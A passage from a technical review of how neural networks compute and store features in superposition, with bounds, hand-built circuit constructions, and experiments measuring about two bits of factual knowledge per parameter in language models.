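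The limit on neurons follows from the limit on bits. Suppose a network has n neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers with n² weights each, and a fixed number of bits per weight. The weights then hold at most Cn² bits for some constant C, so

m' log m' ≤ Cn²

up to another constant. If m' is greater than n, then log m' is greater than log n, and dividing gives m' ≤ Cn²/log n. If m' is n or less, it is below that level anyway once n is large. Computer scientists write this limit as O(n²/log n), meaning at most a constant times n²/log n.

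For example, a single layer of 1,000 neurons with 16-bit weights holds 16 million bits, enough to specify any permutation of up to about 870,000 features. With 2,000 neurons, the limit rises to about 3.2 million features, a little less than four times as many.

This limit on neurons depends on a fixed number of bits per weight. If each weight could use more bits as the task grew, as in the memorisation networks of Vardi and colleagues, the limit on total bits would still hold, but it would no longer imply the limit on neurons.

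### How to compute many ANDs with few neurons

A ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two yes/no features by adding them and subtracting 1. The result is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 features in this way takes 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) compute the ANDs of pairs of features using neurons that are shared between pairs. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and subtract 1 from the sum, so the neuron is active only when at least two features in its subset are present. To read the AND of a pair, they average the outputs of the neurons connected to both features.

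Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each feature connects to any given neuron with a probability of 5%. A feature then connects to about 500 neurons, and a pair of features has about 25 neurons in common. Those 25 neurons all output 1 if only those two features are active and 0 if only one of them is, so their average output indicates whether both are active. A third active feature connects to only 1.25 of the 25 neurons on average, so it adds an error of about 0.05. The 10,000 neurons give approximately the right answer for a typical pair, even though each neuron takes part in more than a thousand pairs.

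By chance, some pairs will share only a few neurons, or share most of them with a third feature. To rule this out for every pair and every sparse input, Hänni and colleagues use more neurons, though the number still grows only as a power of log m. That power is large. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the eighth power of log₂ m is about 25 billion for a million features. One neuron per pair would take 500 billion, so the guaranteed saving is modest even for a million features.

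In a real network, the input features are usually in superposition too. For this case, Hänni and colleagues multiply the input by a matrix that approximately recovers each feature, and combine this matrix with the neurons' own weights. The recovered values contain small errors, and each neuron adds up many of them, so the layer has to be wider. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the allowed error, their main result uses m^(2/3) neurons for m features, or 10,000 for a million. One of their theorems gives √m, or 1,000, for a single layer. The m^(2/3) figure also applies to many layers in sequence, with extra layers in between to round off the errors before they grow. This allows a network to run whole circuits wider than itself.

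These widths are far below the about four million neurons that Adler and Shavit's bound would require for 500 billion arbitrary gates, ignoring constants. This does not contradict the bound, which covers a network that must be able to produce any ordering its trainers choose, whereas "all pairs" is one fixed task that takes almost no bits to specify. Shi and colleagues give the same explanation. In the network of Hänni and colleagues, whoever reads the neurons chooses which AND to use, and each choice needs its own set of reading weights.

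Hänni and colleagues also prove that one can read the AND of any two features from a wide enough layer with random weights, without any training. This matters for counting mechanisms, because the untrained network has learned nothing. They conclude that successfully reading a concept from a network is not strong evidence that the network uses it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives experimental support. A small network trained to compute all pairwise ANDs learned a dense arrangement with only two values for its input weights. Freezing the first layer at random values led to a similar pattern of readouts, and the learned weights improved on the random ones' loss only by a constant factor.

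Adler and Shavit built a network for the harder task, in which the trainers choose the gates and their order. It computes m' ANDs exactly with about √m' log m' neurons, which is within a factor of √(log m') of their lower bound. They give each output its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and send both of its inputs there. A neuron in the channel adds the two inputs and subtracts 1, so it becomes active when both are present. Channels overlap slightly, which causes interference, but averaging over a channel weakens it and thresholds then remove it. No error remains, so any number of these blocks can follow one another. Output channels work badly for a feature that is an input to very many gates, because it would activate too many channels. For such features, Adler and Shavit instead give each input a random set of neurons, as Hänni and colleagues do.

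Adler and Shavit's network for permutations is simpler. One matrix unpacks the n activations into m' approximate feature values, a second puts the values in the new order, and a third packs them back into n activations. They multiply the three matrices in advance into a single n by n matrix, and again use thresholds to remove the noise. If all the unstated constants were 1, 1,024 features would need 320 neurons and about 102,000 weights. That is nearly 12 weights per bit of the lower bound, so the construction is still wasteful at this size.

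For repeated computation with n neurons per layer, Hänni and colleagues can run circuits about n^1.5 wide, while Adler and Shavit reach nearly n² outputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the higher capacity to thresholding after each stage. Shi and colleagues are not convinced that exactness alone explains the gap, because the two results also cover different tasks, depths and sets of inputs.

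### From families of functions to one trained network

A trained network computes one function, and none of these lower bounds applies to a single function, as Adler and Shavit say explicitly. For example, the permutation that reverses the order of 1,024 features can be described in one short sentence, although most permutations of those features take nearly 8,800 bits to describe. Adler and Shavit still conclude that a network's parameter count gives a good estimate of how many features it computes. That follows for tasks with arbitrary outputs, but a network whose features follow shared rules could compute more of them with the same number of weights.

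Adler and Shavit also suggest how the bound might extend to language models. If any two sufficiently different shufflings of a training text of r words led to clearly different models, the weights would need about r log r bits. They do not attempt a proof, and the condition can't hold for large texts. For ten trillion words, r log₂ r is more than 400 trillion bits, but a trillion 16-bit weights hold only 16 trillion, so many different shufflings must lead to models that behave almost identically.

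The constructions also depend on extreme sparsity. Adler and Shavit's network handles two active features at a time. Extending it to v active features multiplies the number of neurons by about v2^v log m, where m is the number of input features. For ten active features, v2^v alone is 10,240. Both groups study yes/no features, whereas features in real networks can vary in strength. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of real features are sparse.

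The existence of suitable weights also doesn't mean that training will find them. Adler and Shavit report that later work, which Adler co-wrote, found output channels in small networks trained by gradient descent. Other evidence is mixed. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons that Braun and colleagues trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network looked like it was computing in superposition because its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues later traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the training target, and found that the advantage vanished when they removed the mixing.

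What a network learns can depend on how training penalises errors. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) covers a similar task, also with 100 features and fewer neurons than features. A network trained on the usual squared error learned half the features perfectly and ignored the other half. A network trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large mistakes much more heavily than many small ones, learned all 100 about equally well. The best alternative without superposition had a fourth-power loss about 26 times as high.

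## Hand-built networks: many small circuits inside a larger one

An AND gate is very small, whereas a mechanism in a language model might need several neurons in each of several layers, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones. In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the method of Hänni and colleagues from gates to small networks of any kind, which they call circuits, and asked how many fit into one larger network.

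Suppose there are T circuits, each with L layers of d ReLU neurons, and the large network has D neurons per layer. Each circuit can have its own neurons if Td is at most D; otherwise, circuits have to share them. As with features, sharing works only if the circuits are sparse, meaning that at most z of them are active on any input and the rest receive zero.

Bushnaq and Mendel gave each circuit a random slice of the large network's residual stream. An embedding matrix writes the circuit's activations into its slice, and an unembedding matrix reads them back. Random slices overlap a little, so each circuit also reads traces of what the other active circuits write. In the MLP layers, they copied each circuit neuron into several neurons of the large network and averaged the copies, so a few disturbed neurons would not spoil the result. They calculated that the large network needs about z times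 as many weights as all the circuits together, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of circuits would then grow with the number of weights (proportional to D²) rather than the number of neurons.

### Noise from circuits that are switched off

This calculation was right for one layer but wrong for several, because it estimated only the interference from active circuits. An inactive circuit has zero activations, but its weights are still part of the large network's matrices. If a little noise reaches the circuit, those weights process it and pass it on. With thousands of inactive circuits doing this in every layer, the noise soon exceeds the signal.

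Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected construction in 2025. It has no residual stream. For each circuit t, the embedding matrix E copies each of the circuit's neurons into S neurons of the large network, and the unembedding matrix U averages those S copies. If w is the circuit's own weight matrix for a layer, the large network's matrix for that layer is

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T,

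where each U refers to the positions of the copies in the previous layer. Reading a term from right to left, U recovers the circuit's activations, w does the circuit's own computation, and E writes the result into the next set of neurons.

Any two neurons from different circuits share at most one neuron of the large network. With S = 6, another circuit can therefore disturb at most one of the six copies. Linsefors and Bushnaq guarantee this by spacing each set of copies evenly and using prime numbers to choose the spacings. They also reshuffle the assignment in every layer, because circuits that kept the same neighbours would pass noise back and forth. They noticed this problem only when they wrote the code.

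In the first layer, active circuits leak into inactive ones through shared neurons, and the typical error in an inactive circuit is about √(zd/D), where the signal has size 1. In the second layer, the weights of all T circuits act on these errors, and some of the result lands in the active circuits. This multiplies the error by about √(Td/D), which gives

√(Td/D) × √(zd/D) = (d/D)√(zT).

If every neuron passed on its noise, each further layer would multiply the errors in the same way, and since Td is larger than D, they would grow exponentially. The ReLU prevents this as long as small input errors leave an inactive circuit's neurons at zero. Neurons that serve only inactive circuits then output zero, so noise can pass only through the few neurons that active circuits use. The error in inactive circuits stays at its first-layer level, while the error in active circuits grows only with the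 square root of the number of layers.

### How many circuits fit

The typical error stays below the signal if T is smaller than D²/(zd²). To protect every circuit on every input, the network must also survive unlucky combinations, which costs another factor of about z log T. Leaving out the logarithm and the constants, Linsefors and Bushnaq put the limit at

T_max ≈ D²/(z²d²).

For D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 2, this is 250,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 if circuits did not share neurons. The 250,000 circuits together have 25 million weights per layer, a quarter of the large network's 100 million. The number of circuits grows nearly quadratically with the width, as in Adler and Shavit's bound.

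The omitted factors matter a lot at this size. With 250,000 circuits, the error formula gives a typical error of 0.71 in the second layer, which is nearly as large as the signal. Putting the logarithm back reduces the limit to about 25,000 circuits. If the typical error in the second layer must stay at or below 0.1, the network can hold only 5,000 circuits, five times as many as without sharing.

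Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that the layer could hold the activations of far more circuits if it only had to store them for a later readout. The limit would then be about e^(D/(8zd))/d circuits, or 10^26 in the example. Doubling the width to 20,000 would raise this number to about 10^53, while the limit for circuits that compute would rise from 250,000 to one million.

### Rotations in superposition

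Linsefors and Bushnaq then built such a network by setting its weights by hand. Each circuit takes a point in the plane and, in each of five successive layers, rotates it about the centre by a fixed angle chosen at random for that circuit. A plain rotation would also rotate noise, but an inactive circuit is required to ignore small errors. So they gave each circuit an on/off signal and made it rotate the point only when the signal is on. The circuit has four neurons per layer, two for the point and two for the signal. The two signal neurons form a step that removes any error smaller than 0.25.

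The test network had 1,000 neurons per layer, enough for 250 circuits without sharing neurons, but it held 557. Each circuit neuron had six copies. An error of 1 means a circuit does no better than a constant guess. The average error stayed below 1 for four of the five rotations when one circuit was active, and for three when more were active. But all 557 circuits beat the constant guess for only two rotations when one circuit was active, and for only one rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit did no better than the constant guess on the first rotation.

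The formula T_max gives 62,500 circuits for this network when z = 1, over a hundred times as many as Linsefors and Bushnaq used. Their error predictions were accurate only while errors were small. Once the noise in an inactive circuit's on/off signal exceeds 0.25, the circuit starts to switch on. This activates more neurons, which let more noise through, and the failure spreads in what they call a seizure.

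Linsefors reports that the theory works in these tests as long as T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For this network, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which is the number that would fit without sharing. If the same threshold applied to the network with D = 10,000 and d = 10, the limit would be 4,000 circuits, so larger networks would gain more from sharing. Linsefors and Bushnaq expect that better error correction would keep the circuits working for more layers, but they think it would be very difficult to fit in many more circuits. Their method is meant for circuits of any kind, and they say a network designed only for rotations could do better.

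### Ping pong: sharing neurons without noise

If exactly one circuit is active at a time, the noise can be zero. *Ping pong computation in superposition*, a LessWrong post, describes such a network. It divides 1,024 neurons into 128 blocks of eight and assigns each circuit its own ordered pair of blocks, (i, j), so there are 128 × 128 = 16,384 circuits.

The input vector starts in block i. The weights from block i to block j are used only by this circuit and contain its first layer. Extra neurons carry codes for i and j. The code for j sends a large negative input to every block except j, which switches those blocks off, and the code for i supplies the circuit's constants. In the next layer, the vector moves back from block j to block i through weights that contain the circuit's second layer. It alternates between the two blocks until the computation is finished. Loading the input and unloading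 the output take two additional layers.

The post's author tested a version with 16,384 random circuits, each eight neurons wide, in a layer of 1,280 neurons. If the circuits didn't share neurons, the layer would hold only 160 of them. The test covered only one-layer circuits, but deeper circuits should work too because the output has the same format as the input. A more compact code for one of the two blocks would reduce the width to 1,159 neurons.

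These circuits share neurons, but no two of them share a weight. Each has 64 weights per layer, so the 16,384 circuits together use all 1,048,576 weights between the 1,024 neurons in one layer and the 1,024 in the next. By the post's parameter count, a better design could fit at most about 35% more circuits into a very wide network, if each circuit is eight neurons wide and ten layers deep.

The drawback is that the input has to identify the active circuit in advance. In a language model, earlier layers would have to compute which circuits the later layers should use. The author still prefers exact constructions, because a deep network can greatly amplify small errors and because formulas for noisy networks leave the constants unknown.

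### Can a network be shorter than the circuits inside it?

Bushnaq and Mendel doubt that a cleverer design could store much more than one circuit weight per network weight. They argue that because every operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify, the shortest description of the large network can't in general be shorter than the combined shortest descriptions of its circuits. They conclude that mechanisms can't form an overcomplete basis in parameter space, meaning a set with more directions than the space has dimensions. Features do form such sets in activation space, so this would be an important difference between features and mechanisms.

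The bound on joint description length offers a test of this argument. The large network and a rule for finding the circuits in it together describe all the circuits, so

L(all circuits together) ≤ L(network) + L(rule).

If the circuits are unrelated, the left side is nearly the sum of their separate description lengths, and Bushnaq and Mendel's claim holds except for the length of the rule. For example, a circuit layer with ten neurons has 100 weights, which take 1,600 bits if they are random 16-bit numbers. A large layer of 10,000 neurons with 16-bit weights holds at most 1.6 billion bits, so it can contain at most one million such circuits. The limit is on bits, not weights. If the circuits worked just as well with 4-bit weights, the same count would allow four million of them, with four times as many weights in total as the large layer has. Neither construction comes close to this.

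The claim fails for circuits that share structure, because the left side can then be much smaller than the sum. In the rotation network, for example, each circuit has 16 weights and four constants per layer, and a single formula gives all of them once the angle is known. Suppose the formula takes 1,000 bits and each angle takes 16. Describing the 557 circuits separately takes 557 × 1,016 bits, or about 566,000. Describing the whole network requires only one copy of the formula, the 557 angles, and a program that assigns neurons to circuits. The formula and the angles take about 9,900 bits, and a program of 500 characters would add 4,000. The network's description is then about a fortieth as long as the separate descriptions combined.

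Bushnaq and Mendel were considering unrelated tasks, and Linsefors and Bushnaq add in the later post that circuits that use one another's results may need separate treatment. But the mechanisms of a language model are probably not all unrelated. For example, Linsefors and Bushnaq note that looking up the Eiffel Tower's city and looking up France's capital both return "Paris", so a network could use the same neurons for both lookups and for every other question with that answer. They suspect that this sharing is partly why language models can store so much, and that a model like GPT-2 may not have many more independent circuits than neurons.

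Even for unrelated mechanisms, the conclusion about parameter space also assumes that each mechanism takes at least as many bits as a weight can hold. A network with W weights has a W-dimensional parameter space, so any set of more than W mechanisms is overcomplete, and counting bits rules out such a set only under this assumption. The circuits in these constructions easily satisfy it because each has many weights. But Gardner's perceptron stores two independent yes/no labels per weight, and each label takes only one bit. If recalling one label counts as a mechanism, the perceptron has twice as many mechanisms as its parameter space has dimensions.

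The count must also include everything that supplies information to the network. A comment under *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a way to cheat. If every circuit has its own input directions, the embedding matrix can pass the active circuit's weights to the network in binary. The network then needs only a program that runs whatever circuit it receives, and the number of circuits no longer depends on the network's size. The commenter calls this silly, since a real network would have to store those bits somewhere, and suggests a fixed input format that uses about log₂ T bits to identify the circuit. Most of the information stored in Basareh and colleagues' networks was likewise in the embedding table.

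### Whether trained networks compute this way

Braun and colleagues trained a network to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, and it seemed to compute in superposition because its loss was unusually low. When a feature is present, its value is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of 1/6. A network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50 therefore has a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, per feature. The 2025 forum version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* gives the trained network's loss as about 0.06.

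The lower loss came from an unintended mixing of the features, which Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The network placed its 100 features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream and read the results back along the same directions. These directions overlap slightly, so each output contained traces of other features. To get a low loss, the 50 neurons had to compute the ReLUs and compensate for this mixing. This is equivalent to training them on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing.

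Bhagat and colleagues found that without M, the loss on sparse inputs did not fall below 0.083. A larger M gave a lower loss, up to a point, and a completely random M gave a similar advantage. To test whether M merely helps training find a good solution, they trained a network with M and then continued training without it. The loss immediately went back to 0.083. The neurons mostly read and write along the 50 or so directions in which M has its strongest positive effect. The researchers did not fully work out how the network uses M, but these tests undermine most of the original case for superposition.

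A commenter on the forum version suggested that squared error was the wrong test. A network that computes in superposition does many things imprecisely, while squared error can reward doing half of them exactly. The commenter proposed a loss that penalizes large mistakes more heavily, a task with discrete answers, or a computation with several steps.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* tries the first of these suggestions. One of its two authors, Stefan Heimersheim, also worked on the earlier study. The new setup has no mixing, so mixing can't explain the result. Training with the powers 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features, so the effect isn't specific to the fourth power. The network gives each feature a codeword of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. To check that these codewords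 identify the features, the researchers moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. In every case, the network's strongest output was then the second feature.

The researchers built a copy of this network, with a loss only 13% higher, from the codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all the others, and a scale for the output. The copy worked slightly better with regular codewords the researchers designed than with the ones from training. Choosing 5 of 50 neurons takes about 21 bits, so the code for all 100 features takes at most about 2,100 bits, while the network has 10,000 weights. Such a short description is possible because the task consists of one function repeated 100 times. For the same reason, the experiment does not test how many unrelated computations a network can learn, though it is good evidence that training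 can make features share neurons.

*Neural networks learn Bloom filters* found a similar code in a network with a different task. The network receives a small set of tokens from a large vocabulary and has to give each of them the same probability and all other tokens almost none. Training gave each token a random-looking set of neurons. The hidden layer marks every neuron that belongs to at least one input token, and a token gets a high score if all its neurons are marked. Programmers call this scheme a Bloom filter. It never misses an input token, but it occasionally accepts another token whose neurons all happen to be marked, so the network is nearly exact on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few, instead of slightly wrong on all of them. The analysis is incomplete because it predicts less even probabilities than the network produces, and its author says there is no evidence that language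 models work this way.

Other trained networks look less like the constructions. In *Computation in superposition*, a network that had learned to recognise valid pairs of first and last names relied partly on superposition and partly on an encoding that avoids it. The network in *Compressed Computation*, which learned the ANDs of all pairs of 100 inputs, used every neuron for every output, even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. With ten or more active inputs, it often used cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs, instead of computing proper ANDs. It was also short of neurons but not of weights, since its readout layer had about ten million weights for 4,950 different ANDs.

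Linsefors and Bushnaq predict that each circuit in a deep network will use only a small fraction of the neurons, because every connection that carries signal also carries noise. The AND network doesn't refute this, because it has only one layer of ReLU neurons and the damaging noise first appears in the second layer. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors trained networks with one computing layer, and their circuits spread over many neurons. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate the conditions in a later layer, the circuits used few neurons, as predicted.

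The networks trained on the fourth power of the error and those trained on sets of tokens also have only one hidden layer, so neither had to stop noise from building up from layer to layer. There is some indirect evidence that deeper networks do this. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* cites experiments in which Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features. Computing in superposition over many layers would require such correction, but a model could also correct errors for other reasons.

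## Training on invented facts: about two bits per parameter

Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge an ordinary training text contains, so researchers have to create their own text to measure how much a network has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies of invented people. For each person, a program picks a name from 160 million possibilities, a birth date from 67,200, a birth city from 200, a university from 300, a major from 100, an employer from 263, and one of two pronouns. The choices are random and independent, so their bits can be summed. The birth date takes 16 bits, and everything except the name takes 47.6. The biographies also mention the city where each person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines it.

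The program then writes six sentences about the person, choosing each from 50 templates and shuffling their order, so the wording changes almost every time a person comes up but the facts stay the same. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on this text alone. Most of the models were slightly modernised versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

### Turning loss into bits

A trained model's loss on each answer is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gives the correct answer, so the loss is lower for facts it has learned better. A model that has learned nothing about a person's birth city does best by giving all 200 cities the same probability, for a loss of 7.6 bits. If training reduces the loss to 1 bit, the weights must supply the other 6.6. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss on the words that state facts and ignore the rest of each sentence, which comes from a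 template.

Names need a separate calculation, because a model cannot predict whose biography comes next. The best it can do is give each of the N people in the data the same probability, for a loss of log₂ N, or 19.93 bits with a million people. A model that had not learned which names are in use would have to do the same for all 160 million possible names, for a loss of 27.25 bits. Learning the names therefore reduces the loss by at most 7.32 bits per person.

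Leaving out small corrections, the weights must contain at least

N × (27.25 − name loss) + N × (47.6 − attribute loss)

bits, where both losses are averages per person. Suppose a model with 25 million parameters has trained on a million people and has a name loss of 20.5 bits and an attribute loss of 4 bits. It has stored 6.75 + 43.6, or about 50 bits per person. That makes 50 million bits in total, or 2 per parameter.

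The formula works because nobody can guess random data more often than chance allows. Suppose the weights have 2^B possible settings. Someone who has never seen the biographies could pick a setting at random and let the model answer every question. The chance of picking the trained setting is 2^(−B), and with that setting, the chance that every answer is right is 2^(−total loss). If the data contain R random bits, the chance of success cannot exceed 2^(−R), so B must be at least R minus the total loss. Allen-Zhu and Li's proof uses a similar count and holds on average over all the datasets the program could have produced.

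The formula gives a lower bound on the information in the weights because it leaves out grammar, the sentence templates, and the lists of possible cities and employers, which the model also has to learn. In another family of datasets, the possible answers were random strings, and Allen-Zhu and Li counted the bits needed to learn those strings too. They varied the number of attributes per person from 1 to 50 and the number of possible values from 10 to 10,000, and the best models still stored at least two bits per parameter.

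### What changes the figure and what does not

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million invented people. The models reached two bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times. No model stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. When storing every fact required at most 1.8 bits per parameter, models learned almost all of them. Depth and width made little difference, except that models with a single layer did slightly worse.

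Attention layers can store facts, although many researchers, including Garcia and colleagues, treat the MLP layers as the place where transformers store them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with no MLP layers, and these also came close to two bits per parameter. The facts don't seem to be divided neatly between layers. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer of a nearly full model, the model could lose much more than that layer's share of the knowledge.

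Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to one or a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer, which used 8.8% of their parameters on each token. Capacity fell by a factor of 1.3, to roughly 1.5 bits per parameter. Counting only the parameters used on one token would give about 17 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit weight can hold. The count has to include the idle experts because they hold facts that other tokens need.

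The models were trained with 16-bit numbers, and rounding the finished weights to 8 bits barely changed their capacity. A model can therefore use about two bits of each 8-bit weight, a quarter of the raw ceiling, for facts alone. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. That result measures the damage from one method of rounding after training, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model trained with 4-bit storage in mind might do better. Garcia and colleagues call the storage rate of language models information-theoretically optimal, meaning that the number of facts grows with the number of parameters as fast as the counting bound allows. Three quarters of an 8-bit weight's ceiling is still unaccounted for, and no theorem rules out a figure above two bits.

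### Exposures

With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the best models stored about one bit per parameter, and architecture mattered more. GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as the designs of LLaMA and Mistral, two families of models with downloadable weights. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this difference to the gated MLPs in LLaMA and Mistral, which multiply two transformed copies of the input together and are harder to train. Removing all MLP layers from GPT-2 reduced the amount it stored by a factor of more than 1.5. Both differences almost disappeared at 1,000 exposures, so these designs learn facts more slowly but can hold about as many.

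One pass through the training data can include many exposures to the same fact. In a large collection of web pages, the capital of the United States may appear a million times and a minor official's birthday once. Repeating a fact in different words takes up almost no capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write 40 versions of each biography, and a network trained on these stored nearly as many bits per parameter as one trained on the templates.

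Varied wording also affects whether the model can use what it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models further on questions about half of the people, such as when a person was born, and then tested them on the other half. The models could answer for nearly everyone whose biography they could complete. Accuracy fell only in models at the limit of their capacity, by a factor of about 1.2. In earlier work, they found that models trained on one fixed wording could recite the biographies but answer almost none of the questions. Such models still stored nearly two bits per parameter, so a low loss on a text does not guarantee that the model can use the knowledge in it.

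Other training text can reduce how many useful facts a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. When the model saw each useful biography 100 times, the extra text reduced its capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Even after 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without the extra text. Capacity did not fall when the extra text repeatedly described the same 1,000 people. With a special token in front of every useful biography, capacity at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 2 instead of 20, presumably because the model could use the token to identify the useful text.

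*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the facts a model recalls to estimate its size when the developer hasn't disclosed it, and cites 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the theoretical link between size and knowledge. Such estimates depend heavily on how often each fact appeared in training and what surrounded it. Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They put the length of these texts at 20.5 billion words, so the comparison holds only if an average word contains less than 0.7 bits of knowledge, which nobody has measured.

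### The cost of one fact

At two bits per parameter, a birth city takes about 4 parameters, a birth date takes 8, and all the attributes of one invented person take 24. These numbers double when each fact appears only 100 times in training. The number of parameters a fact takes therefore depends on how many answers were possible and how often the fact appeared in training.

Earlier studies counted facts instead of bits. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) reports that a model with 55 million parameters could memorise one million facts with 80% accuracy, and one with 160 million parameters could memorise seven million. Between these two sizes, each additional fact required about 17 parameters.

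In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on real facts, mostly from a table of ten million companies. Each fact was a triple, such as (SpaceX, CEO, Elon Musk), and the model had to produce the last item exactly. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts of which it could recall 95%. For a fixed number of passes through the data, capacity grew linearly with the number of parameters outside the embedding table. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million such parameters also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. More passes increased capacity, up to about 1,000. With fewer than 35, the models memorised almost nothing accurately.

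They also repeated the experiment with Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They estimate that memorising all of it in 100 passes would take a trillion parameters outside the embedding table, or about 67 per fact. This is many more than the parameters needed for a birthday in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but 100 passes are too few to reach full capacity, and many Wikidata answers are names, which take more bits than a date. The estimate also extrapolates the fitted line to a model more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one tested.

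A model may also forget facts it has memorised. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on 200,000 facts about book authors, and then on 200,000 company longitudes. Afterwards it could recall none of the authors. A model that can't recall a rare fact may therefore have had enough capacity and exposures to learn it, but lost it later in training.

### The smallest network that holds every fact

Basareh and colleagues at Purdue University reversed the experiment by fixing the number of facts and searching for the smallest transformer that could memorise them all. Their dataset has one fact for each pairing of one of n entities with one of three relations, so the number of facts is N = 3n. The answer to each is one of the n entities, chosen at random. Every entity is a single token with its own row in the embedding table, and the model uses the same table to read its input and to choose its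 answer. A model counted as having memorised the dataset if it answered every question correctly for 50 training steps in a row.

For each dataset, they started with a width of 32, halved it until training failed, and then searched for the smallest width that worked. Each training step included every fact, so one step counted as one exposure, and a model could have up to 40,000 exposures. They also tried 120 combinations of training settings per dataset, each with three random starts.

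All this tuning made a large difference. When they adjusted only the learning rate and the batch size, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75, and the number of parameters outside the embedding table as N^1.5. With the full search, the required width d was close to

d = 2.76 ln(N + 81) − 10.1,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Statistical tests on 11 datasets, from 45 facts to 49,920, rejected a straight line and a power law but not this formula. The evidence for the logarithm comes from the largest datasets, since a power law also fits those with up to 6,240 facts.

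| Facts | Width needed | Share of parameters outside the embedding table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter, counting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 32% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 8% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 1% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

In the largest case, the embedding table has one row of 19 numbers for each of the 16,640 entities and three relations, or 316,217 parameters. The attention and MLP layers add 4,617, for a total of 320,834. Dividing the 700,000 bits of answers by this total gives 2.18 bits per parameter. Leaving out the embedding table would give 152 bits per parameter, which is impossible.

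The 4,617 parameters could hold only 148,000 bits even if each were a 32-bit number used perfectly. At least 552,000 of the 700,000 bits must therefore be in the embedding table.

### Why the width grows so slowly

Basareh and colleagues say that capacity grows exponentially with width and conclude that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate. The first claim is correct for their datasets, but it doesn't imply that each parameter holds more knowledge.

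A constant number of bits per parameter would produce the same logarithmic growth in width. The three facts about each entity take 3 × 14 = 42 bits, and the entity's own row has 19 numbers, so each number holds about 2.2 bits. If the number of entities doubles, every answer takes one more bit, and each row has to hold three more bits. At 2.2 bits per number, the width has to grow by about 1.4 numbers. Over the last two doublings, the measured width grew by 1.3 and 1.7. The number of rows also doubles each time, so the total number of parameters grows slightly faster than the number of facts.

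Another of their experiments kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of entities and relations, which sets the number of rows in the table. With 9,216 entities and one relation, the required width was 6, which left only 522 parameters outside the table. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table had 48 times fewer rows, and the required width rose to 45. The layers outside the table then had about 25,000 parameters, three quarters of the total. The two models stored about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, counting all parameters, so the information had largely moved from the table into the layers.

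Adding layers gave a similar result. At a width of 8, a one-layer model could memorise about 730 facts and a 16-layer model about 4,850, less than seven times as many. But the embedding table also grew less than sevenfold, and at all seven depths tested, the models stored between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter. The deeper models used most of their training budget, so longer training might have improved their results.

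Language models in use don't give each entity its own row in the embedding table, since a name usually takes several tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies used only 3,275 different tokens for up to 20 million people, so most of the facts had to be stored elsewhere. Even so, the number of bits per parameter depends on which rows of the table are counted. Allen-Zhu and Li left out the rows for tokens that never occur in the biographies, which reduced the count for the smallest standard GPT-2 from 124 million parameters to 88 million. If such a model stores two bits per counted parameter, it stores about 1.4 bits per parameter when all 124 million are included.

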